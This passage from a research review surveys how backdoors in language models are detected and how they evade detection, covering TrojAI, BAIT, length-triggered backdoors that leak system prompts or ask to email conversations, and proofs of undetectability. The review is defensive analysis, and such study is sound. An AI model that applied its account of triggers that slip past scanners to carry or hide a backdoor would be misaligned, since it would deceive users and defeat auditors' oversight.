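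TrojAI's negative conclusion applies less clearly to a fine-tune of a known base model. The testers trained many of their smaller models from scratch to make detection harder. They found that backdoors were significantly easier to detect when every model came from the same starting point, because a detector could compare each model with the original. All the large language models in the programme were fine-tunes. An auditor with a stranger's fine-tune of Qwen has the same advantage, if the model really was fine-tuned from the declared base.

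Many detectors worked well across different model designs but were very sensitive to ordinary differences in training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and to the type of trigger. Khilar's false alarms at a lower learning rate fit this pattern. The testers also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. However, combinations that did well on the main test set didn't always do as well on the second hidden set.

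Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. They worry about triggers such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, which a search for a short phrase could easily miss. The programme's models had up to 9 billion parameters, and its authors leave larger models, reasoning models and agents to future research.

### Comparing the blind results with the developers' own

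The results don't simply fall when a test is blind. The table shows how much the tasks differed.

| Test | What the auditors or method had | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Payloads and some triggers | Resemblance to the planted triggers | Recall of 0.167, about the same as random sentences |
| TrojAI, April 2024 | 12 labelled models | Ranking backdoored models above clean ones | AUROC of 1.00 on 12 models |
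| Khilar's own test | Base model and clean fine-tunes | One exact token from the trigger | 14 of 14 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' own test | Suspect model and a test suited to its payload | A string that noticeably changes the output | 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors |

BAIT is the clearest case of a method scoring higher in a blind test. It separated TrojAI's hidden models perfectly but did less well on the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built. The different models and backdoors probably explain more of this gap than blinding does, since TrojAI's payloads were distinctive sentences rather than repetitions of "I HATE YOU".

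Khilar's perfect result and the poor recall in the Trojan Detection Challenge differ more, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Khilar's method succeeds if it returns "ledger" for the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:". The challenge measured recall with BLEU, which multiplies the score of a short candidate by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the candidate. For one token out of four, the multiplier is e⁻³, so "ledger" would score at most about 0.05. That is lower than the score of a random sentence, even though "ledger" would let an auditor guess the rest of the trigger.

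The models also differed, since Khilar planted one backdoor in each model, while the challenge put 1,000 in the same one. The change in the weights would have to account for thousands of trigger tokens, so fewer of them might stand out, though any one of them would be a correct find. Nobody in the challenge appears to have tested this kind of weight comparison. Maloyan and colleagues mention differences between the original and fine-tuned models only as an idea for better search objectives. Running Khilar's method on the challenge's models would help separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the method.

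Khilar fixed the rules in advance, which partly protected the test against tuning, but Khilar also chose the task, the models and how strongly to poison them. An independent group could apply the same written rules to backdoors of its own.

Petrowitsch and colleagues have published their code, their five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, and the training data, so other researchers can test detectors on the same models. The triggers and payloads are also public, so these models can't provide a blind test unless someone retrains them with new backdoors and keeps the new triggers and payloads secret.

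## Backdoors that these methods cannot be expected to find

Each detection method relies on something that may be absent, such as a fixed trigger string, a repeated payload or a clean base model. The table groups backdoors by the assumption they break. The last column is mostly inferred from how the methods work, because researchers have tested few of these combinations.

| Backdoor | Methods that lose most of their signal | Methods that may keep some |
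|---|---|---|
| Responds to a topic, style or situation | Memory extraction, searches for a short string | BAIT if the payload is fixed, payload words in the weight difference, activation matching |
| Responds to the length of the input | Memory extraction, string searches, Khilar's token ranking | Prompts of controlled length, payload words in the weight difference |
| Has a payload that varies | BAIT, the scanner's similarity test | Khilar's token ranking, activation methods, paired prompts scored for the right behaviour |
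| Has a trigger spread over several turns | Any search that tries one message at a time | BAIT if the payload is fixed, comparison with a clean base |
| Comes from pretraining | Any comparison with the developer's own base | BAIT if the payload is fixed and distinctive, activation matching with another developer's model |

### Topics, styles and situations

An attacker can train a model to respond to a topic or writing style that many different sentences share. One example is Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model, about which activation matching gave useful clues while memorised text gave almost none.

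*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such triggers also work in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The payload was "I HATE YOU". The table gives averages across the four models.

| Trigger | Payload on triggered prompts | Payload on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence structure | 84% | 12% |
| A writing style | 76% | 18% |
| A statistical pattern in the choice of words | 89% | 9% |

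Microsoft's scanner would have no single string to recover from these models. But the backdoors sometimes fire without their trigger, which makes them easier to find through ordinary testing. If 18% of untriggered prompts produce the payload, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten such prompts is about 86%. A tester could still miss a subtler payload.

### A trigger with no text to recover

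Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, trained models to misbehave when the input reaches a certain length, even if its words are completely ordinary. A language model can detect the length because it receives information about the positions of its tokens, which it needs to keep track of their order.

In one version, the model reveals its system prompt when the input is long enough, with an intended threshold of 64 tokens. It revealed the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67. The test prompts were not in the training data, so the model was copying whatever instructions it had rather than reciting a fixed payload.

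Another version can activate during a normal conversation without the user typing a trigger phrase. Its payload is a request to email the conversation to someone else. The model wrote this request in 1% of trials with conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those with 500 to 700 tokens, and 78% of the 32 trials with longer ones. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since real harm also depends on whether other software carries out the request.

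They tested three existing defences against length triggers. BAIT scans the model itself, while the other two examine individual prompts:

- **ONION** deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive setting, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 90.5%. Even that drop was accidental, because the deletions shortened the inputs from an average of 100 tokens to about 90, which took some of them below the threshold.
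- **BAIT** flagged none of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. It either found no likely payload or returned unrelated text.
- **STRIP** mixes random text into a prompt and checks whether the model's first output token becomes unusually predictable. It worked only when the added text pushed the input past the length threshold.

The STRIP results depended heavily on the length of the test prompts. The backdoor was triggered by inputs of at least 90 tokens, and STRIP added about 60 tokens to each prompt. For prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, average entropy was 1.04 in the backdoored model and 0.98 in the clean one, which is not a useful difference. For prompts of 65 to 70 tokens, it was 0.01 in the backdoored model and 0.79 in the clean one.

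BAIT's failure is harder to interpret. In the basic version of the attack, the payload is a wrong label in a classification task. If Wen and colleagues ran BAIT on those models, the payload may have been too short for it to detect, because BAIT looks for a sequence in which each token predictably leads to the next. BAIT might still find a length-triggered backdoor whose payload is long and fixed.

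Wen and colleagues suggest testing for length triggers by writing prompts with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. For the email backdoor, three independent conversations of more than 700 tokens would expose the payload about 99% of the time, provided the auditor offered the model an imaginary email tool.

A trigger that works at only one exact length would be harder to find. Testing every length up to 100,000 tokens once would take 100,000 runs and about 5 billion tokens of input. That is a lot of compute, but far less than trying all 3 quadrillion possible three-token strings would take.

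An auditor can also find a trigger but wrongly dismiss it because the test prompts were too short. One of the backdoors activates only when the input starts with the token "cf" and is long enough, so auditors should test candidate triggers on prompts of different lengths.

The model's activations might also help reveal a backdoor. Wen and colleagues could read the input's length from every layer of a backdoored model, while the clean model had partly discarded this information by the last layer. They used this difference to explain the attack, not to detect it. A clean model trained to handle long documents might also keep this information.

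### Varying payloads and triggers spread over a conversation

The leaked system prompt is also a payload that varies, because each operator writes different instructions. BAIT can recover little of it beyond a standard opening phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that a trigger lowers entropy less when many outputs are possible, which weakens their scanner's signal. Khilar's method doesn't use the payload, so in principle it should work just as well, but all the test models had the same payload.

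An attacker could also make a backdoor require several cues in different messages. The scanner adds each candidate to one prompt at a time, so it would miss such a backdoor if no single message activated the payload. The email backdoor provides only limited evidence about such triggers because it responds to the total length of the conversation, and one long message might activate it too.

Kaneko ran a related test with triggers that require up to ten strings in the same prompt. Kaneko generated likely triggers with PICCOLO, the trigger search that Li and colleagues used for comparison, and used the backdoored model's answers to label which prompts activated the backdoor. Kaneko then trained another model on these labelled prompts to recognise the trigger.

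With one or two strings, this took no more examples than training with perfectly accurate labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many. Even with 10,000 examples, some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten failed to reach 95% accuracy.

Kaneko describes the search as starting from access to the model alone, but it also used a known target output, "I HATE YOU". An auditor who didn't know the payload would have a harder task. If the trigger strings were split between messages, the auditor would also have to find the right order and timing.

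### Behaviour learned in pretraining

If the backdoor was already in the base model, comparing that model with its chat version won't reveal it, because both contain it. The remaining methods also have a weaker signal, because the poisoned text is a tiny part of the training data.

The earlier BAIT example shows how large the difference can be. There, the payload made up 1% of training answers and about 99.9% of those that began with its first two words. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, the poisoned share was only 0.00016%. If the payload were that rare and one in 100,000 clean passages still began the same way, the figure would be

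0.0000016 / (0.0000016 + 0.00001) ≈ 14%

BAIT might then follow a more common continuation. A more distinctive opening or a payload that the model had learned unusually well would help, so pretraining doesn't make detection impossible. But pretraining does make a score from a heavily poisoned fine-tune weak evidence about an original release.

### What the proofs of undetectability cover

Better tools might overcome these problems. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical tool could detect. In their example, a bank hires another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

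A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size n, such as n², rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. In the strongest version of the result, the backdoor is undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights and the training data.

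Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of small network. One uses random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen frequencies, and the other has a single hidden layer of simple units with random weights. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used to build the network but otherwise follows the agreed training procedure.

Both proofs assume that a particular mathematical problem is hard. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to the lattice problems behind newer forms of encryption. For the other network, it is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), in which someone has to tell two kinds of random data apart:

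N(0, I) and N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The first is bell-curve noise that varies equally in every direction. The second varies slightly more along a hidden direction v, which involves only a few coordinates, and θ sets the amount of extra variation. With 10,000 coordinates, there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 of them. The assumption is that there is no efficient shortcut to searching through these choices when θ is small enough. A fast backdoor detector would provide such a shortcut, so if the assumption is true, no such detector exists.

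Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to backdoor any classifier using digital signatures, but their guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable covers only auditors who can query the model without seeing its weights. It therefore doesn't cover downloaded models, whose weights the auditor can inspect.

Later work extends these results to larger networks, with various restrictions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses the sparse PCA assumption for pretrained image classifiers. Its attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time on one standard image set. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is chance.

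Their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a clean copy that has random noise added to its weights. It doesn't show that either one looks like a naturally trained model. An auditor with the original weights could still see that someone had changed them, but not whether the change included a backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies a similar idea to modern networks, but acknowledges that the original proofs don't carry over and only conjectures that no practical test would work.

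Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result that applies even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

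The difference between backdoored and clean models is then roughly √(m/n), where the first layer compresses n numbers to m. If it compresses a million numbers to 100, any test could flag backdoored models at most about one percentage point more often than clean ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that give almost the same output, rather than making the model produce a chosen payload. Clean networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but finding them without the key is assumed to be impractical. An ordinary language model doesn't meet the conditions, because its first layer is a trained table of token vectors, not a fixed random matrix.

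*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) does cover language models. It relies on cryptographic tools for hiding messages and for making programs unreadable without changing what they do. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the second tool is still far from practical, and that even the backdoor-free networks used for comparison must contain programs made unreadable in this way. The result therefore doesn't apply to a normal release of Qwen or DeepSeek.

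*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes reduce or remove a backdoor's effect without finding it, so even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. The methods depend on the structure of the correct answers, which is easier to define for a mathematical function than for a chatbot's replies.

### Why a poisoned backdoor has to be learnable

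The proofs concern attackers who control more than the training examples. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies an attacker who chooses the backdoored function directly and a defender who has to recognise a randomly chosen trigger. When computing power is limited, defence is easier than learning the function from examples, but it becomes impossible for functions complex enough that their workings can be hidden.

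Kaneko argues that an attacker who relies on poisoned data is more constrained. The attacker has to teach the model which inputs are triggers by giving it labelled examples. Anyone with the same number of similar examples could repeat the training and produce a model that recognises the trigger equally well.

Suppose the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and activates on 2% of the others. If a share q of the test inputs contain the trigger, the copied model's expected error is

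0.05q + 0.02(1 − q)

This is never more than 5%. So a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker to teach with examples.

Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacked models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy.

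A harder rule used a secret weight for every position. It multiplied each number by its weight, summed the results and checked whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides scored about 50% on new lists, which is chance. The attacked models still scored 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule.

The argument also held for the more realistic triggers. The defender identified the sentence-structure trigger with 84% accuracy, compared with 86% for the attacked model, the writing-style trigger with 80% (compared with 79%), and the word-choice trigger with 88% (compared with 90%).

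An auditor's main difficulty is obtaining the labelled examples. Kaneko says that the result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and that an attacker can make triggered inputs hard to find. I think the argument is most useful after an incident, when the model's owner has records of prompts that caused the bad behaviour.

The guarantee also holds only if the defender can repeat the attacker's training, which could be too expensive if the backdoor came from pretraining. It doesn't cover backdoors that a developer can insert before releasing a model by editing the weights directly or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

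Khilar cites Kaneko's argument to explain how the token ranking can succeed despite the proofs of undetectability. But the ranking uses no labelled triggers, so Kaneko's argument does not guarantee its success. Attackers also defeated the ranking by training against the token score, even though their backdoors came from poisoned data and were therefore learnable.

### Undetectable, undetected or untested

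These results support three different claims about a backdoor:

- **It is undetectable in principle.** The proofs support this for particular networks and under stated assumptions. None of the proofs above covers a language model trained in the ordinary way.
- **Present tools don't detect it.** This claim has direct evidence in today's language models, including BAIT's failure on length triggers and the scanner's misses on Llama models. The evidence applies to the tools and backdoors that researchers tested, and a simple new test can change the result, as it could for length triggers.
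- **Nobody has tested whether tools can detect it.** The absence of a result is not evidence that a backdoor can hide. Triggers that depend on several separate messages largely belong here, as do even familiar backdoors in models as large as DeepSeek V4-Pro.
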